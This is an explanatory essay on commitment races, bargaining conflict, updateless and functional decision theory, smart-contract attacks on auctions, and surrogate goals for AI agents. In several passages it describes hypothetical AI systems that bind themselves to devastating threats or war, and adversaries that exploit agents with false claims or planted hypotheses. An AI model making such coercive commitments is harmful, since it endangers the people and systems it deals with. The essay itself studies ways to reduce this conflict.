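An agent that demands 40 always gets 40. If the other agent demands 40 with probability q, demanding 60 gets 60q on average, which is more than 40 when q is above 2/3. So an agent that is 70% sure the other will demand 40 should demand 60.

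The game has an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. Each demands 40 with probability 2/3 and 60 with probability 1/3, which gives the two demands the same expected payoff. Both agents demand 60 in 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of meetings, and then neither gets anything. Each agent averages 40, the amount it could guarantee by always demanding 40 and less than the 50 it would get from an even split.

Conflict would be rarer if it were more destructive. If each agent lost 100 when both demanded 60, demanding 60 would be worthwhile only if the other agent yielded with probability above 7/8, and the equilibrium rate of conflict would fall to 1 in 64.

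These rates assume that each agent correctly estimates how often the other yields. If both think the other yields 80% of the time, both demand 60 and they always conflict. Two copies of one deterministic agent with the same information would always make the same demand as each other, so they would conflict either every time or never.

To avoid the problem, an agent might demand 60 unless it finds that the other agent has made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni notes that an opponent who knew about this exception could exploit it by making a high demand. Each agent therefore has a reason to leave out the exception, which restores the original problem.

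### When both sides only want to be fair

Agents can also end up in conflict without trying to exploit anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each bind themselves to punish bullies severely, but define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, each is already committed to war against the other.

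The two definitions can give very different splits. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 hours on a machine. The first can use every hour, but the second has work for only 50, and each values an hour it can use at one unit. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each, because 50 × 50 is the largest possible product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 hours and the second about 33, so that each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If each agent demands its share under the definition that favours it, the demands add up to about 117 hours, and each sees the other as a bully for demanding more than its fair share.

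### Would reputation or intelligence prevent this?

People rarely fight to the death over how to divide something, partly because they care about their reputations. A child who expects more bullying tomorrow has a reason not to hand over his lunch money today. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation usually dominates when the stakes are low, but he gives several reasons why it might not restrain AI systems:

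- An AI system could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, while people find it hard to bind themselves for life.
- Others may find it easier to verify an AI system's commitments.
- Some AI systems may be too powerful for their victims to retaliate against.
- An AI system facing a devastating threat may care little about later encounters, or may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit its weakness.

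He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight destructive wars, especially where no authority can stop them. Repeated dealings don't fully protect an agent either. The folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, shows that a long enough relationship can have many stable outcomes, some very lopsided, and an agent that commits early can try to force the one it prefers.

Another objection is that any system gullible enough to rush into commitments would also fall for many other arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be too foolish to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. He suggests looking for other such arguments that might work on AI systems.

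In April 2025 a forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligence (ASI) would have no reason to hurry. An agent's main deadline is the moment it looks at the other side's commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes before looking. The post also recommends making commitments less brittle, and proposes a rule for dividing a pie in which overlapping claims cause limited damage. An agent that claims 51% destroys anything the other side takes beyond 49%, then destroys a further half a point of the other side's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both sides follow this rule, each ends up with 47%, so they lose six points in total over a two-point overlap. The extra punishment is meant to make overclaiming risky. Without it, an agent could claim 70% and still be sure of getting 49% if the gamble failed.

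The same rule would leave each of the two agents that demanded 60 with 20 units instead of nothing. But a milder conflict also makes the high demand more tempting. If nothing else in the example changed, demanding 60 would be the better choice whenever the other agent yielded with probability above 1/2, and the equilibrium rate of conflict would rise from one in nine to one in four.

DiGiovanni raises a related difficulty for a proposal by Yudkowsky, in which agents who disagree about fairness make a series of counteroffers. Each counteroffer is worse for both sides than the last, so neither side profits from starting with a greedy demand, and the two should still reach an agreement better than conflict. But one side may refuse to take part because it suspects that the other, once sure of avoiding the worst outcome, would demand more than it otherwise would have. The other side could promise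 not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without that assurance.

The day after the April 2025 post, its writer put the chance that his solution worked at 75%, because an agent might imagine the other side's commitment accurately by accident. Three days later he described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give in to opponents who had locked in an ultimatum before they could know about the exception. This would save it from fights with those opponents without encouraging anyone else to lock in an ultimatum. But if agents reason like this, an opponent who blindly locks in an ultimatum wins after all. He still thought his rule could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

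### Giving in only some of the time

An agent that always refuses unfair terms loses everything when it meets an opponent who can't back down. In *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin recommends a gentler policy from Yudkowsky's fiction, in which the agent gives in with a probability just low enough that the opponent gains nothing by making the threat.

Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the other player accepts with probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 he could have had by making a fair offer. If he offers only $1, the other player accepts with probability just under 5/9, so he again averages slightly less than $5.

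In Chicken, with the payoffs above, the fair arrangement is for Ann and Bob to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average of 2. If Ann throws out her wheel instead, Bob swerves 97% of the time. She then averages (0.97 × 5) − (0.03 × 100) = 1.85, so she would have done better to toss the coin. Bob averages about −4, which is much better than the −100 he would get by never swerving but worse than the −1 he would get by always swerving. He accepts the lower average to discourage people who can foresee his policy from committing first.

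Bob's calculation requires knowing what the threat is worth to Ann, and she has a reason to lie about that. If winning is really worth 10 to her, Bob's 97% gives her an average of 6.7, while a coin toss would give her 4.5. Samin says that an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs should refuse.

Repeated offers cause another problem. A proposer who can try again can offer $1 first, which the other player accepts about 5/9 of the time, and then offer $5 if that is rejected. He averages about $7.20. Rejecting any unfair later offer wouldn't stop him, because his second offer is fair. Samin would always reject such a proposer's first offer, explain the policy to him, and treat his next offer as the last. One reader objected that people sometimes have honest reasons to improve an offer.

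Samin would respond in the same way to a stone with "Threat" written on it, meaning an opponent whose behaviour is completely fixed, because someone may have fixed it in the hope that others would give in. But an agent should swerve for a real boulder, and readers of Samin's post noted that this gives adversaries a reason to pretend to be boulders. Adversaries can also send a representative who really can't give way. For example, a company can have its complaints handled by staff who have no authority to grant refunds, so customers gain nothing by bargaining with them. An AI agent with fixed instructions could be used in the same way. Samin's answer is to ask whether someone created the obstacle to influence people, but the agent may be unable to find out.

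### Why should the other side adapt?

DiGiovanni calls this general approach the Fair Policy. An agent following it makes a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that even if everyone agreed on what was fair, the policy would solve the problem only under one of two assumptions.

The first is that almost all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt the Fair Policy. DiGiovanni doubts this because agents may have learned to bargain against different opponents and may have to commit before they are very capable. Two agents that follow the same decision theory could still model the situation differently or start from different priors.

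The second is that the other side will observe the policy and choose its best response. But an agent with a Fair Policy avoids adapting to the other side's demands, because adapting would make it exploitable. The other side can reason the same way, commit to a high demand, and expect the fair agent to adapt. Updatelessness doesn't remove this symmetry, since two agents that ignore each other's demands are again playing Chicken.

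DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He expects greedy demands not to be the norm, because more kinds of agent will accept fair ones, which makes fair demands safer. But he disputes the claim that smart agents are sure to avoid such conflict. Conflict always looks wasteful afterwards, but an agent may still find the gamble worthwhile beforehand if it cares little about the damage or is confident that others will yield. This seems right given the 60/40 example, where the fair agent's policy deters only opponents who take it into account before they commit.

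### Commitments for sale

Making a binding commitment that others believe is usually difficult, but smart contracts make it easy and public. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers. It can hold money and make payments, anyone can read it, and its creator can't control it once it is running.

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a contract as a way for a player to delete some of its own future moves. Later contracts can respond to earlier ones, and an earlier one can specify a punishment for deploying the wrong contract later. In this model, going first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy a contract that commits it to nothing. But the model assumes that each player sees the earlier contracts before choosing its own, which the two agents that both demanded 60 could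 not do.

Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a contract can threaten another contract's owner without analyzing how that other contract works, because it only has to check whether the owner has deployed one exact piece of code.

A separate paper, *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023), shows how a bidder could use this to ruin an auction. Suppose two identical items are for sale and three bidders each want one. The bidders value an item at $8, $10 and $12, they know one another's values, and winners pay what they bid. Normally the two who value it most each bid just over $8, enough to beat the third.

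The $12 bidder now deploys a contract that will bid two cents if the other two bidders commit to bidding one cent each, and its usual bid of just over $8 otherwise. If they comply, the attacker is sure to win one item, and the auction awards the other at random to one of the two tied bidders.

| | Normal auction | If both comply |
|---|---|---|
| $8 bidder's average gain | $0 | About $4 |
| $10 bidder's average gain | About $2 | About $5 |
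| $12 bidder's gain | About $4 | About $12 |
| Seller's revenue | About $16 | 3 cents |

The other two bidders do better by complying, so the seller loses almost everything. The bidders have formed a cartel without having to negotiate or trust one another.

The attack can also hurt a bidder. Suppose three bidders value an item at $25, $50 and $75. The $25 bidder deploys a contract first, threatening to bid just over $50 unless the others bid one cent. The $75 bidder would have gained about $50 in a normal auction. It will gain only about $25 if the attacker carries out the threat, so it accepts a half chance of a nearly free item, worth $37.50. A standing refusal to give in would have protected this bidder if the attacker had known about it in time, because carrying out the threat would mean paying over $50 for an item worth $25 to the attacker.

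The attack works only if the bidders' values are fairly close together. If the three values were $8, $20 and $22, the middle bidder would gain about $12 in the normal auction but only about $10 on average from the lottery, so it would not comply. In a larger auction, the attacker can guarantee items to a few such bidders, and can also allow for some bidders who don't know about the attack. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that if many bidders have values drawn evenly from a range, the attack almost always works as long as bidders outnumber items by no more than about 53%. Bidders who dislike risk would be harder to persuade.

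The attack also applies to second-price auctions and to the system the Ethereum blockchain uses to sell transaction space. Ethereum users pay a base fee, which the system destroys, and can add a tip to get priority. The attack would eliminate most of the tips but not the base fee. These are mathematical results about idealised bidders, not reports of real attacks. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that blockchains might replace or supplement such auctions with lotteries, and that the same analysis may help predict what advanced AI systems with internet access will do.

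Some transactions are safe from these attacks. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if the possibility of such commitments leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They compared two escrow contracts that hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive, and found that only one was resilient. With the other, a seller could deploy a contract that forced the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that had arrived, and so lose a deposit. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) found that a market game with one buyer and two or more vendors isn't resilient if the buyer prefers to get things sooner.

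A designer can quickly check whether a two-player game is resilient if both players can see every earlier move. For games in general, no known method can solve every large case in a practical amount of time. However, a game that is resilient when a given number of players can commit is also resilient when fewer can, so a designer who has shown that a market is safe when everyone can deploy contracts doesn't need to check smaller groups.

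## Does choosing policies in advance remove the exploits?

A commitment protects an agent only against dangers it has foreseen, and only if it commits before the other side moves. An updateless agent tries to get the same protection without preparing for each danger. Whenever it has to act, it works out which policy (a plan that gives an action for everything it might observe) looked best from its prior, and follows that policy as though it had committed to it from the start.

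### Paying for a toss you have lost

The usual example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $1. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows these rules and trusts him. The coin lands tails, and he asks for the dollar.

A CDT or EDT agent refuses because it knows that paying will gain it nothing. An updateless agent compares the expected values of policies before the toss. Paying on tails is worth (0.5 × $10) − (0.5 × $1) = $4.50 and refusing is worth nothing, so it pays. CDT and EDT agents would also commit to paying if they could bind themselves before the toss.

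In general, an updateless agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

U(π) = Σ P(π → o) × u(o)

where the sum covers every possible outcome o, u(o) is the value of that outcome, and P(π → o) is the prior probability that following π leads to it. What the agent observes never changes these probabilities. It only determines which part of the policy the agent carries out.

The formula doesn't specify what a policy can influence. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives one answer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, they show the same answer. An accurate model of an agent likewise reaches the same decision as the agent. When an FDT agent considers a different choice, it imagines that the predictor foresaw that choice too. It doesn't imagine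 changes in things merely correlated with its choice, such as the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. An agent following the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer chooses whole policies, so it also pays the predictor.

An agent can gain a lot by following such policies predictably. In a case that goes back to Parfit, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents wouldn't pay once they were safe, so they can't honestly promise to. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, they lose $990,000 on average. An FDT agent would pay, and it loses $10,990 on average, mostly because of the 1% chance that she wrongly takes it for a liar.

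### Which schemes stop working?

Several of the earlier schemes rely on the agent re-evaluating its options after learning something. The table shows the agent's average result under two policies, as calculated before the adversary acts. The results for the blackmail cases are calculated for predictors that are never wrong.

| Scheme | Agent gives in | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Virus that will crash the stock market | −$100 million | $0 |
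| XOR blackmail, with a 1% chance of termites | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |
| Monday's 20-cent fee to avoid the Adversarial Offer | −$0.20 | $0 |
| Bets in Sleeping Beauty's coloured rooms | −$2 | +$1 |

An updateless agent refuses in every row. It makes $1 in the last row because it keeps the favourable bet from Sunday and turns down the bets in the rooms, which would cost it $3 on average.

Choosing a policy in advance does not by itself remove the exploit in the third row. Suppose an agent makes a plan on Monday for both days, but counts only the plan's causal effects. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the agent thinks no plan can change what is in the boxes. It keeps its 20 cents, plans to buy the more promising box, and loses 25 cents on average. An FDT agent also keeps its 20 cents, but it declines to buy a box because it treats her prediction as depending on its plan.

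Updatelessness would also help the judge whose prosecutor designs misleading tests. She could stick to the policy of convicting only on the result of a perfect test, which an ordinary judge would abandon if the defendant was probably guilty.

Choosing policies in advance does not stop Pascal's mugging. An updateless agent with unbounded utilities still pays the mugger, because the vast prize he promises outweighs its tiny probability as much when judged from the prior as it does later.

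### Anyone can claim to have tossed a coin

Counterfactual mugging assumes that the agent trusts the predictor, but anyone can tell an agent that a coin has landed tails and ask for a dollar.

Suppose eleven strangers deal with an agent that always pays. Two are honest, and nine are liars who toss no coin and always ask for $1. On average, one honest stranger gets heads and gives the agent $10, and the other gets tails and takes $1. The liars take $9 in total. The agent breaks even, so paying is worthwhile only if the chance that a stranger is honest, judged before he speaks, is above 2/11, or about 18%.

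The liar can lower this threshold by naming a bigger prize. If he asks for c dollars and says he would have paid R on heads, the agent should pay when the chance that he is honest is above 2c/(R + c). For a $1 request and a supposed prize of $1 million, the threshold is about one in 500,000. This resembles Pascal's mugging, except that nobody can catch the liar breaking his promise, because by his own account he owes nothing when the coin lands tails.

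Few strangers are likely to be honest, also because someone who really offers the original deal loses $4.50 on average each time he meets an agent that pays, while a liar gains a dollar just by sending a message. An updateless agent whose prior reflects this will refuse almost everyone, so the scheme works only on agents that overestimate how common honest offers are.

The agent can also protect itself with a more selective policy, such as paying only people with a verified record. An honest coin-tosser should have paid out on about half of his tosses with agents that pay. Liars could fake such a record by paying accomplices. A safer policy is to honour only tosses announced beforehand, with the prize already held by a third party. The agent would miss honest offers that came without notice, but probably not many.

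### Mistakes in the prior

An updateless agent can also lose because its prior is wrong about the people it will meet. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a game of Chicken in which Alice meets a driver who moves first. If he swerves and she goes straight, she gets 0. If he goes straight, she loses 1 by swerving or 10 by crashing. A normal driver predicts her policy perfectly and goes straight only if she would then swerve. A "crazy" driver always goes straight.

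Let p be the prior probability that the driver is crazy. If Alice's policy is never to swerve, she crashes only into crazy drivers and averages −10p. If her policy is to swerve whenever the driver goes straight, both kinds of driver go straight and she always gets −1. So if p is below 1/10, she should never swerve.

If p is 5%, Alice averages −0.5, which is better than the −1 of an agent that bases its choice on what it sees and so always swerves. But when a driver goes straight, Alice drives into him even though she can infer that he is crazy, since a normal driver would have swerved.

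If 30% of drivers are really crazy, the same policy averages −3. If Alice believes that 20% are crazy when none are, she gives way every time and the normal drivers win. They therefore have a reason to make her designer think that crazy drivers are common. Someone who would profit from a crash would want the designer to think they are rare. Alice can correct such errors over many games if her policy includes learning from past encounters, but her prior determines how much each encounter changes her beliefs.

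A single strange hypothesis in the prior can also control an updateless agent indefinitely. Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, imagines a world of lizards who reward agents for having a policy of updating in the ordinary way. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 1% chance that it is in a world where lizards pay $1,000 to anyone who would refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. This adds $10 to the expected value of refusing, which is more than the $4.50 expected value of agreeing to a mugging. The agent would refuse honest muggers on Earth even after it became certain that it didn't live among lizards.

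One commenter objected that an ordinary Bayesian agent has a similar problem if it thinks a god might reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that evidence can lower an ordinary agent's probability for such a god, whereas an updateless agent keeps weighing the lizards by their prior probability. This also makes the imagined attack through the universal prior more worrying. An agent that updates on evidence could eventually dismiss the civilisation in Adversaria if the civilisation's simulations made false predictions, but an updateless agent would still care about rewards there.

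Demski also imagines a predictor who returns every week about the same past coin toss. Each time, he asks for $100 and says that if the coin had landed the other way, he would have been giving the agent $10,000 a week. If the agent values every dollar equally, the fiftieth payment is as good a deal as the first when judged by its prior, so the agent pays for as long as he keeps coming.

Weighing the two possible worlds differently would limit the loss. Demski suggests treating them as two parties who bargain over a policy. In one example, the agent starts with $500, faces five requests, and maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds. It pays twice and then stops, because paying twice gives $20,500 × $300, slightly more than the $30,500 × $200 from paying three times. This is only a sketch of a theory, but it shows that an agent could keep some of the benefits of updatelessness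 without letting one unlucky toss ruin it.

### What should an agent let itself learn?

Some researchers who have tried to formalise updateless choice conclude that every fact an agent could learn involves a trade-off. Letting its choices depend on the fact helps the agent respond well to its situation. But it may also give others a way to influence its actions, or stop it from following a policy that was better on average.

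This applies even to mathematical facts. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the dollar if the digit is odd. An agent that thinks odd and even are equally likely values the policy of paying at $4.50. If it then computes the digit, finds it odd, and acts on that result, it will refuse to pay. A predictor that can foresee this will treat the agent as a refuser. Yet the agent might need to compute the digit for some other purpose.

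An agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore. An opponent can still influence that decision if the agent bases it on what it has learned, and if the agent relies on its prior instead, the decision is only as good as the prior. Many compromises exist between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and the best one depends on the agent's prior.

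Two updateless agents can therefore still ruin each other. If two drivers both use Alice's reasoning, and each thinks there is a 95% chance that the other will predict its policy and give way, neither swerves and they crash, as in a commitment race. Two copies of one program that knew they were copies would see that they would both choose the same policy, so they would reject one that led to a certain crash. Agents with different code or different priors can't rely on choosing the same policy.

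Defenders of updatelessness reply that such an agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted, which may mean acting as if it had learned nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that FDT agents never expect to be worse off for learning something, while an EDT agent might pay for a blindfold. On this view, an updateless driver who learns that a bully has locked his own steering wheel doesn't have to swerve and can go straight often enough to make bullying unprofitable.

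This is a good answer to the charge that updateless agents must stay ignorant, but it doesn't show that they will avoid conflict. An agent still has to decide from its prior how to respond to what it learns. If one agent rarely yields to bullies, given its prior, and the other's prior is that almost everyone yields, they can clash even though both know what is happening.

Superintelligent agents may find a way to coordinate anyway, as some people expect, but greater intelligence doesn't make every problem easier. Improving a chess program, for example, doesn't help it beat a copy of itself. Bargaining may be similar, since agents that are better at reaching agreements may also be better at finding ways to take a larger share.

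One proposed compromise is for the agent to be updateless about observations but to update on the results of calculations. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, although it would lose money on muggings that used digits of pi. But an opponent may refuse to make the same compromise and commit to a demand before thinking about the agent at all.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 but wrote in 2023 of being unsure whether it was on the right track. One puzzle Dai listed concerns a population of mostly updateless agents and a few CDT agents, who are paired at random for a single prisoner's dilemma and can't tell one another apart. Suppose 90% are updateless and reason alike, and the scores are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. The updateless agents average 2.7 if they cooperate and 1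 if they defect, so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect and average 4.6, profiting from the norm the others follow without having to predict any particular agent.

Dai also pointed out that updateless theories assume an agent doesn't care more about the copy of itself making the decision than about its other copies, though people seem to. This mismatch matters less for an AI system whose designer can choose its goals.

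### Revising the prior

An agent may also lack a hypothesis. Alice might never have thought of crazy drivers, so her prior would give them no probability. Macé and colleagues call an updateless agent closed-minded if it keeps to its original plan when it thinks of a new hypothesis. An open-minded agent revises its prior to what it now thinks the prior should have been at the start, then follows the policy that looks best from the revised prior. This isn't conditioning, because the agent had no earlier probability to update for the new hypothesis.

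Suppose Alice plans never to swerve. A driver goes straight at her, and she realises for the first time that some drivers might be crazy. If she decides that she should have given this a probability above 1/10, she now swerves, which saves her life if the driver really is crazy.

But a normal driver who foresees this will go straight to give her the idea that he might be crazy. She then loses 1 to a driver who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. If she assigned equal probabilities to new hypotheses, she would put the chance of a crazy driver at 1/2, so just mentioning the possibility to her might be enough.

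Macé and colleagues show that any open-minded agent must sometimes either let others exploit its new ideas or follow a policy that looks bad from its own revised prior. They prefer to accept some exploitation. This seems right when a crash is much worse than giving way, but it lets an adversary use a well-chosen idea much as the prosecutor uses a well-chosen test.

Their proposal doesn't specify how the agent should choose the revised prior. One popular rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses fixed, but a new idea can be a good reason to change them. They also leave open how to handle mathematical uncertainty, whether an agent should be open-minded about its values, and when an open-minded agent would choose to close its mind. It might do so if others found a closed-minded policy easier to predict, since that would make the policy a more effective commitment.

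Demski gives another reason to revise a prior. Suppose designers want an AI system to start from human beliefs, but can't tell which of two candidate priors represents those beliefs better. If using the wrong one could be catastrophic, the system should find out which is right instead of committing forever to a mixture of the two. Demski thinks people are in a similar position with their own priors. A commenter replied that someone could exploit this kind of learning too, and that no general rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones.

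### Is FDT good advice?

Academic philosophers have mostly rejected FDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that an agent that knows exactly what each option will lead to should always take the better one. His counterexample has two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would choose the right box. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face a predictor again. FDT recommends the left box, because agents that would take it almost never find a bomb there.

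The same principle would forbid paying the driver who rescued the agent from the desert, so a defender of FDT can reject it. But the bomb case shows how much an FDT agent risks by relying on the story it has been given. If it ignores the possibility of forgery, it could die to save $100. If it values its life at $10 million, taking the right box is the better policy when there is more than a one in 100,000 chance that someone would plant a bomb and forge the predictor's note.

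MacAskill also points out that most predictors don't run a copy of the agent. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. FDT would probably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, which is the choice it was meant to avoid. A seller could exploit this by predicting an FDT agent's choice from its purchase records instead of its code. The agent may then reason like a CDT agent and buy a box in the Adversarial Offer.

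There may be no clear line between the two kinds of prediction. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators are doing the same sum if the sign means "positive" in that country, but not if it means "negative". He concludes that whether two machines run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their outputs, and that FDT's advice therefore depends on this too.

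Schwarz's related complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory* is that an FDT agent has to imagine a mathematical function giving an output it doesn't give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement, so the agent can't use this supposition to tell whether a box would be full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that working out what depends on a decision procedure is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Until someone solves it, a designer can program an agent with FDT's answers to particular problems but not with the general theory.

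Schwarz also considers it insane to refuse a blackmailer who wants a one-time payment of $1 to keep a ruinous secret. An agent already facing that choice does much better by paying. FDT agents, which refuse, do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets blackmailed. Schwarz agrees that an engineer choosing a rule for an agent's whole life should count this, but denies that it settles what is rational. The engineer's question of which rule to choose is the relevant one for someone worried about adversaries.

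Even then, FDT can make an agent worse off for no benefit. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and thinks that his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, because his father would have followed that advice. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT advises him to have children, although he already exists whatever he does.

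Schwarz instead proposes keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about. A proud agent that would rather suffer exposure than submit to blackmail will refuse to pay, even under CDT. In mechanical blackmail, where paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, the agent would have to value its pride at more than $999,000. The designer would also need a definition of blackmail that adversaries couldn't get around.

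## Can agents be designed to lose less when threatened?

Refusing threats, committing early and choosing policies in advance are ways to discourage threats, but they don't limit the damage when someone carries out a threat anyway, as Parfit's forgetful bomber did. A surrogate goal is meant to limit that damage. It leaves the agent as likely to give in as before, but directs the threat at something the people it serves don't care about.

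*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses, she may waste her money and hurt Bob. To avoid this, Bob gives the agent an extra goal before any threat is made, which is to stop Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent must care about this exactly as much as it cares about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn $100 instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

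Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $600, that the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and that his agent gives in to 70% of such threats. If Alice carries out her threat whenever the agent refuses, Bob loses an average of (0.7 × $600) + (0.3 × $1,000) = $720 per threat. With the surrogate goal, he loses only the $420 from giving in. Alice does equally well either way, so she has no reason to object. Bob also doesn't need to estimate how strong her position is, as he would if he wanted to pay her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

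Bob still loses the market 70% of the time. Baumann says in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that the idea does not address resources lost to extortion, and suggests combining it with other defences. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Baumann named it in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems.

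### Choosing the decoy

In Baumann's example, an agent that cares most about survival decides to care even more about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter from existing. Such spheres almost never occur, so the new goal hardly affects its ordinary behaviour. The agent could instead object only to spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat, but then it must be able to tell threats from offers.

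A threatener shouldn't be able to target the surrogate goal and the original goal at once. "Prevent murder" would be a bad surrogate for survival, because a death threat targets both. Even if the surrogate goal is to prevent a sphere from being made, someone who wants to raise the stakes might threaten to make the sphere and also kill the agent. Baumann therefore suggests that the agent should regard larger spheres as worse, so that a threatener can raise the stakes by threatening to make a larger one.

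The threatener must also believe that the agent has changed. An agent that has already adopted the goal has a reason to hide it, because publicizing it invites threats. It is therefore easier to announce the change beforehand or build the goal in from the start. If the threatener doesn't believe the announcement, he threatens the original goal, and the agent is no worse off than if it hadn't changed.

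Finally, the surrogate should be neither easier nor harder to threaten than the original. If it is easier, the agent attracts more extortion. If it is harder, threateners may punish the agent for adopting it by harming what it originally cared about. This balance is hard to maintain, because a change in mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap. Bob's agent has a similar weakness, since someone with counterfeit notes could threaten to burn "$100" at almost no cost.

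If the agent cares equally about both harms, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original kind of threat. DiGiovanni instead describes a discount, where the agent might respond to a threat to burn $99 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. A larger discount could compensate Alice for the risk that the agent doesn't really care about burned money.

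Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar scheme, objected that the modified agent would want to change its goals again. It now dreads platinum spheres, so it has a reason to adopt a second decoy to protect itself from sphere threats, or to delete the first. Baumann thinks the agent could prevent this by binding itself not to make further changes. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals at all, because taking sphere threats seriously could be part of its best policy.

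### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce SPIs with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a negotiator, who can send the army to demand the desert or keep the army at home to defend existing territory.

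| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The countries could also raise no armies and send only their leaders to make demands. The payoffs would then be the same, except that if both demanded the desert, there would be no war and each country would get 1.

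So both countries forbid their negotiators to raise an army, but tell them to treat a clash of demands as though it were still worth −3 to each side. They might do this by tying the negotiators' pay to the table above. The negotiators then face the same choice as before and should make the same demands. If those demands clash, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise the outcome is the same as before.

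Neither country needs to say who deserves the desert or estimate the risk of war, because the scheme compares each outcome only with the one it replaces. If each negotiator demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, the scheme would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. It would also help if they always clashed, and would do no harm if they never did.

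Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the negotiators never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions are plausible for a negotiator who really cares about the payoffs in the instructions. But a negotiator who knows that no war can follow, and acts on that knowledge, will make more demands.

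### Programs that read each other's code

If a country disarms and its rival raises an army anyway, the rival gets 5 and the unarmed country gets −5. Each country therefore wants its instructions to depend on the other's.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. One example is the pair of programs, discussed earlier, that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Aliceland could submit the instruction "if Bobbesia's program is analogous to this one, play the unarmed game, and otherwise send the army to demand the desert". If Bobbesia submits the analogous program, neither gains by switching to another. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can implement any SPI this way, provided the original game would have given each of them at least as much as it could guarantee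 itself against a hostile opponent.

Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions, as when Bob adopts a surrogate goal and Alice responds to it. A player who can bind its agent could instead commit to demanding whatever suits it best. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that opponents may already be committed to resisting such demands, out of a sense of fairness or to protect a reputation, but have no reason to resist a change that leaves them no worse off.

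### When no harmless clash is available

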